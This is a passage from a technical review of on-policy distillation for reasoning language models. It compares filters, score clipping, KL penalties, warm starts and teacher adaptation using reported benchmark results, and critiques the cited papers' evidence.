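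The reliability of the teacher's score at a position cannot be observed directly, so the mask has to be based on something easier to measure, such as the length of the response, the position of the token, the final answer or the agreement between the models. The formula divides by the number of positions kept, so if the mask keeps one position in ten, each counts ten times as much as before. A filter can therefore help by concentrating training on useful text, even if the text it drops did no harm.

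### Responses that hit the length limit

The crudest filter drops every unfinished response. Cui and colleagues used it in the earlier experiment in which a collapsing Qwen3-1.7B-Base student recovered, and also tried it with two larger teachers. The table gives average accuracy on AMC23 and the AIME sets from 2024 to 2026.

| Teacher | Without the mask | With the mask | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
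| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% | 2.58 |

Some of these gains come from only a few answers. Each AIME set has 30 problems with four attempts at each, so one correct answer is worth 0.83 points. With the 4B teacher, the rise on AIME 2024 from 3.33% to 8.33% is six more correct answers. With the 8B teacher, the masked student got one fewer answer right on AIME 2025 and two fewer on AIME 2026, and its whole average gain came from AMC23. The most consistent gain was on AMC23, where accuracy rose by 4.5 to 4.8 points with all three teachers.

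In the 4B run, the mask removed roughly 90% of responses and will have discarded some useful feedback with them. A response that ends in a loop often begins with a sound attempt, and the token that starts the loop may receive the teacher's largest penalty, as in the earlier invented example where it scored −5.3. The mask discards that penalty too, so it keeps the student from training on loops but doesn't teach it to avoid starting them.

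Reaching the length limit is also an imperfect sign of repetition. The response that consisted of ".slfwith" on more than 2,000 lines stopped by itself after 6,465 tokens, below the 8,192-token limit, so this mask would keep it.

The larger problem is that masking also removes long but sound answers. In the successful pair with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, about one in eight of the initial student's AIME responses reached the length limit without severe repetition. Masking would have dropped responses like these from a run that was already working. It would also remove more responses to hard problems than to easy ones. Suppose that half of a batch comes from easy problems, where 5% of responses hit the limit, and half from hard ones, where 60% do. After masking, hard problems supply only 30% of the remaining responses, and those are the shorter attempts. Cui and colleagues tried the mask only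 on the collapsing student, so they did not measure the effect of losing sound answers in a working run.

### Training on the opening only

Stopping the rollout early avoids the late positions and saves the compute needed to generate them. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut every training rollout after a fixed number of tokens and distilled on what the student had written before the cutoff. In a second version, the limit started at one token and grew by 256 after each update. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and each run lasted 60 updates on a machine with eight processors. At test time the student could write up to 16,384 tokens. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, to test whether the training carried over beyond mathematics.

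| Trained part of the response | 1.7B student: hours | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | 8B student: hours | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2% | 9.1% | – | 5.2% | 26.5% |
| First 256 tokens | 2.4 | 4.8% | 1.5% | 3.2 | 30.8% | 58.9% |
| First 2,048 tokens | 5.0 | 7.3% | 12.0% | 9.8 | 39.2% | 61.3% |
| Growing limit | 30.8 | 10.6% | 39.4% | 53.0 | 44.0% | 66.1% |
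| Up to 16,384 tokens | 68.6 | 10.0% | 41.3% | 148.3 | 44.2% | 66.5% |

Training the 8B student on the first 2,048 tokens took less than a tenth of the computation of full training, and the student scored five points lower on AIME 2024. The 1.7B student did much worse outside mathematics. After training on 256 tokens, it scored 1.5% on MMLU-Pro and 1.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, so the student was probably failing to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on early tokens alone can make a small student better at starting a solution but worse at continuing one.

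The growing limit avoided this problem and matched full training. This is weak evidence that late positions are unreliable, because the limit had reached 15,105 tokens, close to the full length, by the last of the 60 updates. The average limit was about 7,550 tokens, or 46% of the maximum, which roughly accounts for the saving in computation. The result shows that the student did not need late feedback at the start of training. A student prone to late collapse would still train on the same long rollouts at the end.

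Zhang and colleagues also compared training on different 1,024-token windows of full-length rollouts, using the 8B student. After 30 updates, the student trained on the first window scored 34.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.0% for the next window and 23.8% for the last. If reliability declined steadily with position, the last window should have been the worst. Some responses may have been short enough for their last 1,024 tokens to include the opening, which would make the comparison less clear. All of these students still scored above the base model's 5.2%, and the student trained on all positions scored highest, at 40.0%.

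Zu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their student did better when the loss covered only the first fifth of each response than with full training. Their method, O²PD, uses this cut-off and also changes how it compares the two models, as described below. The next table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. It includes early stopping rollout (ESR), a 2026 method that trains on a fixed number of opening tokens.

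| Student and teacher | Ordinary distillation | ESR | O²PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 24.91% | 25.32% | 26.80% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B | 34.67% | 34.09% | 39.48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 45.29% | 46.79% | 50.58% |

The paper's text reports a gain from ESR on all three pairs, but its table shows a small loss on the second. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of its run. On the third pair, using only the first fifth of the response improved on ordinary distillation, but applying O²PD's new comparison to the whole response gave a larger improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how O²PD compares the models rather than from the positions it leaves out.

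A proportional cut-off adapts to problems that need longer solutions, but it requires the complete response, so it saves no generation time. Loops also move the cut-off later. If a student starts a loop at token 1,500 and continues to token 16,000, the first fifth runs to token 3,200, and more than half of the trained text is repetition. A fixed limit of 1,000 tokens would exclude the loop. Training on the first fifth also did not keep responses short. With the third teacher, whose own responses averaged 11,751 tokens, the O²PD student averaged 19,631, slightly more than the 19,129 under ordinary distillation.

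Other methods adapt to the mismatch between student and teacher in each response. *Prune-OPD* (Gan et al., 2026) tracks how well the two models match along the response, reweights later scores after signs of drift, and cuts the response when the accumulated drift exceeds a budget. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (Wang et al., 2026) weights each token's loss using the mismatch accumulated over the prefix, without a hard cut.

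Once a loop is under way, the student and teacher agree again, so a check at a single position no longer detects a problem, but a running total of their mismatch still includes the disagreement at the start. However, ordinary text also adds to the total. If sound text has an average divergence of 0.05 per token, a thousand tokens add 50, far more than a single disagreement of 5.3 at the start of a loop. A fixed limit on the total could then cut long, sound responses while missing an early loop.

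### Cutting only the wrong answers short

In self-distillation tests by Wang and colleagues, the teacher could still finish long prefixes from correct responses, but not from incorrect ones. Their filter therefore keeps the whole response for training if the student's final answer is correct, and only the first 100 tokens if it is wrong. They had derived this cut-off from the teacher's entropy.

They also use a different loss for each group. At a fixed prefix, with p the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's, the two directions of KL amount to different advantages:

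forward KL: q/p − 1

reverse KL: log(q/p)

Forward KL and reverse KL scores always have the same sign but differ in strength. When the student gives a token ten times the teacher's probability, forward KL scores it −0.9 and reverse KL scores it −2.3. When the teacher gives it ten times the student's probability, forward KL scores it +9 and reverse KL scores it +2.3. Wang and colleagues use forward KL on correct responses, where they want strong encouragement and mild penalties, and reverse KL on incorrect ones.

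The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another competition set.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary self-distillation | First tokens only (ESR) | Outcome-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 42.3% | 38.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.4% |

Cutting every response short, as ESR does, gave no gain over ordinary self-distillation in this setting. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied their 100-token cut to correct responses too, when they removed the cut, and when they swapped the two losses. The outcome-guided version also damaged other skills less than ordinary self-distillation did. After training on mathematics, the 4B model's score on a coding benchmark dropped from 60.3% to 54.1% with the outcome-guided version and to 49.2% with ordinary self-distillation.

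The test without a cut does not isolate unreliable guidance as the cause, because the cut also changes how much weight each position gets in the loss. The loss averages over the positions kept in each response, so keeping only the first 100 tokens of a wrong 5,000-token response gives each of them 50 times its former weight. Some of the benefit could come from this heavier training on the openings of wrong responses.

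The rule also can't be applied until the response is complete, because the treatment depends on the final answer. It works poorly when a student reasons well for 3,000 tokens and then makes an arithmetic slip, because the filter discards 2,900 tokens of sound work along with the slip. It also discards the token where the mistake begins, which is where the teacher has the best chance to correct it. The 100-token cut-off comes from a teacher that had the reference solution in its prompt, and a separate teacher might need a very different cut-off.

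### Scores that contradict the outcome

Gan and colleagues use the final answer to decide whether to trust the teacher's verdict on a whole response. Let G be the average teacher advantage over the response, and let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their filter keeps the response if

(2R − 1) · G ≥ 0

It thus drops correct responses with a negative average score and wrong responses with a positive one. It does not change the scores of individual tokens in the remaining responses.

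Gan and colleagues tested the filter in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer or run a program against tests. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives the average on three programming benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 40.68% | 45.88% |
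| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 44.34% | 49.43% |
| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 64.43% | 69.34% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (code) | Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning on code | 55.04% | 58.97% |

The filter reuses scores that training already needs. It raised the time for one run from 4.38 to 4.48 hours.

These are large gains for such a simple rule, but the reason for them is less clear than it seems. The average advantage is nearly always negative, so the filter mostly sorts responses by correctness. With the 8B student, 94.25% of responses had a negative average during training, and the filter dropped 48.63% of all responses. At most 5.75 points of that 48.63% were wrong responses with a positive average, so at least 42.88 points, or 88% of the dropped responses, were correct. By the same arithmetic, at least 89% of the responses it kept were wrong.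 For R1-Distill-7B, at least 89% of the dropped responses were correct, and at least 76% of the kept ones were wrong.

Gan and colleagues write that the filter keeps nearly all correct responses at the beginning of training and more of them later, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Going by the published figures, their students learned mainly from the teacher's negative feedback on wrong answers. That could still be a good way to train, since Ding and Zhang cite earlier work in which models improved by learning only from negative signals. The filter may also help by preventing training from making correct responses less likely. This could help even if the teacher's feedback on the dropped responses was sound. For example, the filter removes a correct response that averages −0.01 per token, even though such a response matches the teacher almost perfectly.

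Tests with parts of the filter raise further doubts about what it detects.

| Responses used to train Qwen3-8B-Base | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.30% |
| All | 44.34% |
| All except correct ones with a negative average | 45.31% |
| All except wrong ones with a positive average | 45.83% |
| All except both conflicting kinds | 49.43% |
| Only the two conflicting kinds | 43.41% |

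Training only on the supposedly misleading responses still gave 95% of the improvement from training on all responses. Removing only correct responses with a negative average gained 0.97 points, removing only wrong responses with a positive average gained 1.49, and removing both gained 5.09. The additional 4.1 points from removing the wrong responses as well as the correct ones is surprising, because those wrong responses make up less than 6% of the total. Repeated runs would show how much of this is due to chance.

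*Uni-OPD* (2026) compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using zero as the dividing line. It requires the lowest average score among the correct responses to exceed the highest among the wrong ones by a set margin. If the group fails, it either discards the group or adjusts the scores. This is a better test of whether the teacher can grade, since a useful grader may score every response negatively. But in the comparison by Gan and colleagues, Uni-OPD reached only 45.20% with the 8B student, and a run with four responses per prompt took 14.41 hours. If the simpler filter worked by finding the teacher's grading errors, the more careful test should have done at least as well. The difference fits better with the simpler filter helping by changing the mix of correct and wrong responses.

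Ding and Zhang found no benefit from removing responses with contradictory scores, but they judged the contradiction only on the final-answer tokens, so the two filters removed different responses. They also found that a student did about as well when trained with the teacher's scores on only the 20% of tokens it had considered least likely as when trained on all tokens. Training on its most likely tokens brought no noticeable improvement, whether the scores came from the teacher or were random numbers between −1 and 1.

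The method they propose, On-Policy Self-Adaptation, keeps this selection of tokens and drops the teacher. Let H be the student's entropy at a selected position, and let H_min and H_max be the lowest and highest entropy among the selected positions in the same response. Each selected token then receives the advantage

−1/2 − (H − H_min) / [2 · (H_max − H_min)]

which runs from −0.5 where the student is most certain to −1 where it is least certain. In their development runs on AIME 2024, this weighting reached 50.0%, against 35.13% for ordinary distillation. Giving the stronger penalties to the more certain positions made training unstable between steps 350 and 450. The method needs no checkable answers, unlike the noise analysis that led to it. But it penalises every unlikely token, including a good one. If a student would write "Wait" with probability 0.01 after a mistake and happens to do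 so, the method makes that correction even rarer.

Outcome-based filters only work on tasks with checkable answers, which excludes most conversation and open-ended writing. These checks can also be unreliable. When Cui and colleagues read solutions by hand, they found three problems on which a trained student had reached the right answer through an invalid derivation, and two on which the automatic checker had missed valid solutions. A filter based on the final answer would keep each invalid derivation in full as training text.

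### Whether to trust agreement

Methods that detect drift, such as *Prune-OPD*, use falling agreement between teacher and student as a sign that the teacher has become unreliable. Yu and colleagues take the opposite view in *Mismatch Matters*. Their method, TIDE, trains the student at positions where the two models disagree. In their control experiment, the untrained student averaged 6.87% on nine benchmarks. Training only on the 60% of positions where the models matched best raised this to 7.18%, while training only on the 20% with the largest mismatch raised it to 14.58%.

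The experiment shows that the student learns little from positions where it matches the teacher, but it does not show that feedback at those positions is misleading. Ding and Zhang measured an advantage of exactly zero on 29.2% of tokens in their own student's responses. A filter that keeps only positions where the student and teacher agree removes most of the training signal.

Training on the mismatched positions also produced the very long responses described earlier, and mismatched stop tokens may partly explain why. A penalty like the −6.7 in the earlier stop-token example would almost always put the stop token among the 20% of positions with the largest mismatch, so the filter would keep the penalty while dropping most of the text around it. Merging the stop tokens before filtering would test this explanation.

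Neither rule is right everywhere, because agreement and disagreement each have good and bad causes.

| Situation | Do the models agree? | Keep positions where they agree | Keep positions where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, routine working | Yes | Safe, but little to learn | Drops it at little cost |
| Established loop | Yes | Keeps worthless text | Drops it |
| Mistake that the teacher accepts | Yes | Trains on its continuation | Drops it |
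| New mistake that the teacher rates low | No | Loses the correction | Keeps the correction |
| Sound step in an unfamiliar style | No | Avoids an unfair penalty | Keeps the penalty |
| Stop token that the teacher does not use | No | Avoids an unfair penalty | Keeps the penalty |

Measuring how long the teacher and student agree can help with loops and mistakes the teacher accepts. Xin and colleagues cut the text before a long stretch of low KL, which keeps an early disagreement and drops the degenerate agreement after it. This rule also discards long stretches of correct routine working, and it does not address unfair penalties.

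The overlap gate in O²PD may look like a rule that trusts agreement, but it drops no positions. Zu and colleagues use overlap to choose the loss. Among the trained positions in an update, they find the lowest and highest overlap ratio, and then set

α = 1 − 2 · (overlap − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An α of 1 gives forward KL, −1 gives reverse KL, and values in between blend the two. If overlaps range from 0.2 to 1.0, a position with an overlap of 0.4 gets an α of 0.5, which is closer to forward KL.

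The gate addresses the weakness of reverse KL on tokens the student almost never writes. If there are two options and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 0.6 while the student gives it 0.001, reverse KL pushes its raw score up by about 0.007, and forward KL by 0.599. In the runs by Zu and colleagues with ordinary top-k training, positions that began with an overlap below 0.3 hardly changed. Their average overlap rose from 0.265 to 0.282, and 87.3% of them stayed below 0.3.

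O²PD also adds an entry to the comparison for the total probability of all tokens outside the list of likely ones. Ordinary top-k training rescales the probabilities on the list and so ignores their total. If the teacher puts 0.95 on the listed tokens and the student only 0.40, in the same proportions, the ordinary loss is zero. With the extra entry, the loss also compares the remaining 0.05 with 0.60. In low-overlap positions the list holds the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, and in high-overlap positions it holds only the tokens that both models favour. Removing the extra entry reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the new comparison.

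This gives the student stronger guidance where it differs most from the teacher, which makes O²PD closer to Yu and colleagues' work than its name suggests. Stronger guidance can also do more harm when the teacher is wrong. Forward KL would help by pulling the student strongly towards a stop token it never uses, but it would pull just as strongly towards a confident continuation of a mistake. Restricting the loss to the first fifth of the response reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

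A filter doesn't need these indirect signs when a single token identifies the fault. OpenOneRec, a recommendation model, cuts the student's response after a forbidden token. Because the cut comes after the token, training can still penalise that token, but the text that follows is left out of the loss. The rule is exact and takes little compute, but it can't catch a loop or a wrong step made entirely of permitted tokens.

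## Bounding the signal, anchoring the student and adapting the teacher

A filter discards some of the teacher's scores and leaves the rest unchanged. Developers can instead keep the student's whole rollout and limit how much any one score counts, hold the student close to text that still ends properly, or retrain the teacher on the kind of text it will grade.

### Limiting extreme scores

A token to which the teacher gives almost no probability can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens in an update. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* tests two ways of shrinking such scores. Let A be a token's teacher advantage. Hard clipping moves any score outside a fixed range to the nearest end of the range:

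clipped A = min(max(A, c_min), c_max)

Log-scale compression shrinks large scores smoothly and barely changes small ones:

compressed A = sign(A) · log(1 + |A|)

The next table applies both to invented scores. The paper does not give its clipping limits, so the table uses −2 to +2 as an illustration.

| Token | Advantage | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an established loop | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
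| Ordinary disagreement | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| First token of a loop | −5.3 | −2 | −1.84 |
| Stop token that the teacher does not use | −6.7 | −2 | −2.04 |

Both methods weaken unfair and useful penalties by about the same amount, and neither affects a loop already under way. They also don't change the target at each prefix. The average update is zero only if all tokens have the same limited score, and because both models' probabilities sum to one, that happens only when the student matches the teacher. But a small student can't match the teacher at every prefix, so the limits change which mismatches it corrects first.

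Limiting scores could still slow the formation of loops, because a large penalty on one token raises the probability of all the others. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.60 to the right next step, 0.30 to restating an earlier sentence, and 0.10 to an odd token. The teacher also gives restatement 0.30, but gives the odd token only 0.0001. The odd token scores −6.9 and lowers the average advantage to −0.60, so restatement receives a push of 0.30 × 0.60 = +0.18, although the models agree on it. Clipping at −2 raises the average to −0.11 and reduces the push on restatement to +0.03. It also reduces the push on the right step, from +0.45 to +0.16, but by a smaller factor.

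A cap on the advantage keeps the token in the update with a smaller weight, unlike the loss cap that made loops more common in Huang and colleagues' runs.

The measured gains are modest. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Clipped | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

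The paper reports that clipping substantially improves results on every benchmark with the smaller teacher, but its table shows losses on three of the seven. It attributes the reversal between the two teachers to the size of the mismatch, arguing that compression preserves the ranking of extreme scores, which helps if those scores carry information and hurts if they are mostly noise. This is plausible, but differences of one or two points between runs are weak evidence for it. The paper also does not explain why its text puts the clipped student of the 4B teacher near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, while the table lists 13.5%.

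Clipping worked better with Qwen3-1.7B, a student that had already been post-trained. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 44.4% with the 1.7B teacher, which scores 41.9%, and 45.2% with the 4B teacher. For the same student, the reported accuracies of two other methods that used a 30-billion-parameter teacher were 35.2% and 37.3%. There was no ordinary distillation run for this student, so the results do not show how much clipping contributed. In the training curves for the base student and the 4B teacher, responses are shorter with clipping than without.

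### Comparing more tokens at each prefix

Fu and colleagues make the signal less dependent on any one token by using the top-k comparison described earlier, over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens:

loss at one prefix = Σ p̂ · log(p̂ / q̂)

Here p̂ and q̂ are the student's and teacher's rescaled probabilities. The researchers call this *local support matching* and combine it with two other changes. In top-p sampling, the student draws each token only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Special-token masking leaves out markers that the two models encode differently, such as the tags around reasoning.

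Masking alone raised the average score of sampled-token training from 36.4% to 40.7%, close to the 41.7% that local support matching reached without masking. Local support matching also depends heavily on the sampling rule. On AIME 2024, it scored 23.6% with top-p sampling but 17.7% without it, below the 20.4% of sampled-token training.

One possible reason is that the list usually omits the tokens that most need a penalty. When the student samples a token to which the teacher assigns very low probability, the sampled-token loss penalises it directly. The top-K loss compares the two models only on the teacher's most likely tokens, then moves on to the next position, where the prefix now includes the unlikely token. A student that puts 1% of its probability on such tokens would produce about 160 of them in a 16,000-token response. Top-p sampling keeps most of them out of the text.

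Training collapsed quickly without the rescaling, and very short lists made it unstable. The method also helped outside pure mathematics. When Fu and colleagues alternated training between mathematics and ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, the method averaged 41.7% on mathematics, against 34.8% with sampled tokens, and succeeded in 95.3% of games, against 90.6%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a student with 1.5 billion parameters completed 57.8% of tasks, compared with 50.0% under sampled-token training.

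Small changes to the list can reverse these gains. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's list gave the best mathematics average in single-task training, 42.9%. In the alternating setting, the same change gave 26.9%, below the untrained student's 28.2%. Fu and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary and do not rank the variants.

Comparing the two models' next-token distributions at a single prefix cannot detect a loop, however many tokens the comparison includes. For example, both models might give the next token a probability of 0.999 after "12 × 12 =" in a sound solution, and do the same inside a loop. If the remaining probability is spread in the same way, any loss that uses only these two distributions is zero in both cases because the models agree. The two cases differ in the text before the prefix, so detecting the loop requires information from other positions,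 such as earlier repetitions or how long the agreement has lasted.

Comparing the models' probabilities over more of the vocabulary can help earlier, while the models still disagree about whether to repeat. But the sampled-token comparison gives the same average update as the full-vocabulary one, only with more noise. Any change in how often loops form would therefore have to come from the lower noise, the shortened token list or the sampling rule.

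Top-p sampling can trap the student in a loop. With a top-p limit of 0.9, once the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, the student can't draw any other token. A student that continues a loop with probability 0.95 leaves it after about 20 tokens on average under unrestricted sampling, but under this limit it never leaves unless the probability drops below 0.9. Fu and colleagues' top-K runs produced shorter responses than the sampled-token baseline, so this trapping did not dominate their training, but it could matter for a student that already loops often.

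### Reference solutions and a penalty for drifting

A change to the token scores leaves the student free to write whatever its updates make likely. Luo and colleagues, who traced their three collapses to repetition that feeds on itself, add two restraints in a method called Stable-OPD. Its loss is

distillation loss + λ · (loss on reference solutions) + β · KL(student ‖ starting student)

where λ and β set the strength of the two additions. For every prompt, the batch contains four student rollouts and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, which the student learns to imitate in the ordinary supervised way. The last term penalises the student for moving away from its initial probabilities on the prefixes it visits.

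The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher in the distillation runs.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 33,000 solutions, then ordinary distillation | 28.0% |
| The same with the KL penalty | 29.7% |
| The same with the KL penalty and reference solutions | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuning on all 46,000 solutions, no distillation | 31.9% |

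Most of the improvement came with the reference solutions, but they also gave the student 13,000 additional worked answers. The last row is the fairest comparison because that student was trained on the same 46,000 solutions. The full method scored 3.8 points higher. With a 7-billion-parameter student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, Stable-OPD reached 47.6%, at least 3.5 points more than ordinary distillation or fine-tuning on all the solutions. Luo and colleagues did not test the reference solutions without the penalty, so the 6.0-point difference between the third and fourth rows may depend on using both.

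Reference solutions can counter runaway length. When nearly every rollout hits the length limit, the batch contains almost no stop tokens, so sampled-token training can rarely reward stopping. Each reference solution ends properly, and if the supervised loss includes the final stop token, as it usually does, every step contains 64 examples of a response that stops. Consistent with this, truncation and repetition stayed flat in the 1.5B student's run with OpenThinker3-7B. With R1-Distill-7B they still rose slightly near the end, so the restraints may have delayed the problem in that pair rather than removed it.

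The KL penalty works differently, by changing what the student aims for. At a fixed prefix, let p be the student's probabilities, q the teacher's and r the starting student's. The student then minimises

KL(p ‖ q) + β · KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p · [(1 + β) · log p − log q − β · log r]

and the minimum lies at a weighted geometric average of the two models:

p proportional to q^(1/(1+β)) · r^(β/(1+β))

Suppose that at the end of a finished answer, the starting student stops with probability 0.80 and the teacher stops with probability 0.05. Otherwise, each continues.

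| β | Best probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.001 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 31% |

A penalty coefficient of 0.001, the value used in Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, has almost no effect on the target. A useful coefficient has to be hundreds of times larger, but it then also limits what the student can learn from the teacher. Even a strong penalty does little once the text is in a loop, because the starting student would continue the loop too.

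### The same restraints on larger students

*SimpleOPD* tests a strong penalty on students far larger than those in most of this literature. The teacher is again SU-01, and the students include Intern-S2-Preview (about 30 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion). Without restraints, both wrote longer and longer responses. Intern-S2-Preview still gained some accuracy, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost some. In one failure case, a response reached the correct answer to an AIME problem and then repeated the same check 972 times.

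Leaving termination tokens out of the loss only slowed the growth in length, but a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 brought Intern-S2-Preview's truncation rate almost to zero. The table gives the model's scores on ProofBench, where another language model grades written proofs, and on two sets of problems with checkable answers.

| Training of Intern-S2-Preview | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
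|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| Distillation with termination tokens masked | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Distillation with the KL penalty | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| Distillation with both | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

The masked run scored almost as well as the run with the penalty, even though its truncation rate rose sharply later. The researchers chose each run's most accurate checkpoint, which can hide a late collapse. The table has no row for unmodified distillation, so it shows that distillation with these restraints works but not how much accuracy they add. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with both restraints, rose from 26.8 to 42.4 on ProofBench.

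The best penalty strength depends on the teacher-student pair. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a student from a different model family, coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 gave ProofBench scores of 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0, up from 30.8 before training. AIME 2025 scores were higher at 0.5 and 1.2 than at 1.0, so the differences among the three may be mostly noise.

With both restraints in place, longer rollouts also helped. Raising the rollout limit in training from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the ProofBench score from 38.8 to 44.5 for Intern-S2-Preview and from 40.1 to 42.4 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. But in Li and colleagues' experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, accuracy levelled off or fell once the limit passed 7,000 tokens. The larger students and the verbose teacher could explain the difference, but the result suggests that late positions are not harmful in themselves when the student's text stays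 sound.

### Warm starts

Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses before distillation, as Li and colleagues did, makes its text more like the teacher's from the first step. Cui and colleagues repeated their failing run, changing only the student's starting checkpoint to a fine-tuned one that Li and colleagues had released. The student never developed the long, repetitive responses that had ruined the original run.

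The warmed student averaged 16.38% on AMC23 and three years of AIME problems, compared with 10.16% for the student that started from the base model and 13.24% for that student when the researchers masked its unfinished responses. But the warmed student was already stronger when distillation began, and the comparison doesn't include its score at that point. Its 6.22-point lead over the unmasked base student therefore combines gains from fine-tuning and from healthier distillation, which makes the lead less convincing evidence of healthier distillation than the absence of a collapse.

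The warm start may also have worked because it taught the student to use the teacher's stop token. Yang and colleagues found mismatched stop tokens in this pair, and training a student to imitate the teacher's complete responses would normally fix that mismatch.

Fine-tuning the student before distillation does not guarantee stability. All three collapses that Luo and colleagues reported followed fine-tuning on 33,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A difference in writing style between student and teacher is unlikely to have caused two of them, because the teacher in those runs, R1-Distill-7B, had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's text. The reference solutions in Stable-OPD in effect continue the warm start throughout training, which may explain why they helped where the initial fine-tuning had not been enough. Both approaches need a stock of good solutions, and a warm start on the teacher's own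 text requires the teacher to write all of them.

### Training the teacher on student prefixes

All these changes leave the teacher as it was. Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation (SPTA), from *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains the teacher before distillation begins, so that it learns to continue from the student's text.

The student first writes four responses to each training problem. The software picks one at random and cuts it at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length. The teacher then writes eight continuations of this prefix, each earning a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with GRPO makes the successful continuations more likely. The student's tokens serve only as context, so the teacher does not learn to write like the student. After this stage the teacher stays fixed, and ordinary sampled-token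 distillation follows.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each teacher reached the right answer when continuing student prefixes of different lengths, and averaged the results over five sets of competition problems. The teacher Qwen3-4B continued prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher R1-Distill-7B continued prefixes from R1-Distill-1.5B.

| Share of the student's response in the prefix | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-7B, adapted |
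|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Adaptation made Qwen3-4B worse at solving problems from scratch but much better at recovering from a student's failed attempt. The student solves only 12.5% of these problems alone, yet the adapted teacher reached the right answer 47.7% of the time after reading 90% of the student's response. It did almost as well as after reading only half, which suggests it often abandons the student's attempt and starts again. The original teacher's decline does not by itself prove that student text is the cause, because the test included no teacher-written prefixes for comparison.

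The students improved too. The next table gives their average accuracy on the same five sets.

| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.5% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.6% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.6% | 42.0% | 42.8% |

The second row uses the teacher-student pair that stagnated in Li and colleagues' experiments. It also stagnated here, with a gain of 0.6 points, but adapting the teacher to the student increased the gain to 3.7 points. Choosing a compatible teacher mattered far more, since the unmodified JustRL-1.5B raised the same student's score by 12.4 points.

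Extra training might improve any teacher, whatever text it starts from. According to Zhang and colleagues, *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that giving teachers further reinforcement learning on the task can mitigate distillation failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a control teacher on complete problems without student prefixes, using the same algorithm, settings and number of updates. In the two pairs where they made this comparison, the teacher trained on student prefixes produced the better student, which is good evidence that the starting text matters and not only the amount of training.

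Training on the task alone has had mixed results elsewhere. In the training curves of *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, it made Qwen3-1.7B a better teacher but Qwen3-4B a worse one. With clipping, the paper's final averages for the two trained teachers differ by only half a point, so the contrast may be smaller than the curves suggest.

SPTA adds a compute-intensive stage before distillation. Each teacher update uses 2,048 continuations, eight for each of 256 prefixes, whereas each distillation step uses 256 student rollouts. The teacher must generate the continuations token by token, which ordinary distillation doesn't require, and developers must be able to change the teacher's parameters. The reward also requires checkable answers. Because the prefixes come from one student, a new student may need a newly adapted teacher.

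### Whether learning to finish teaches a model to grade

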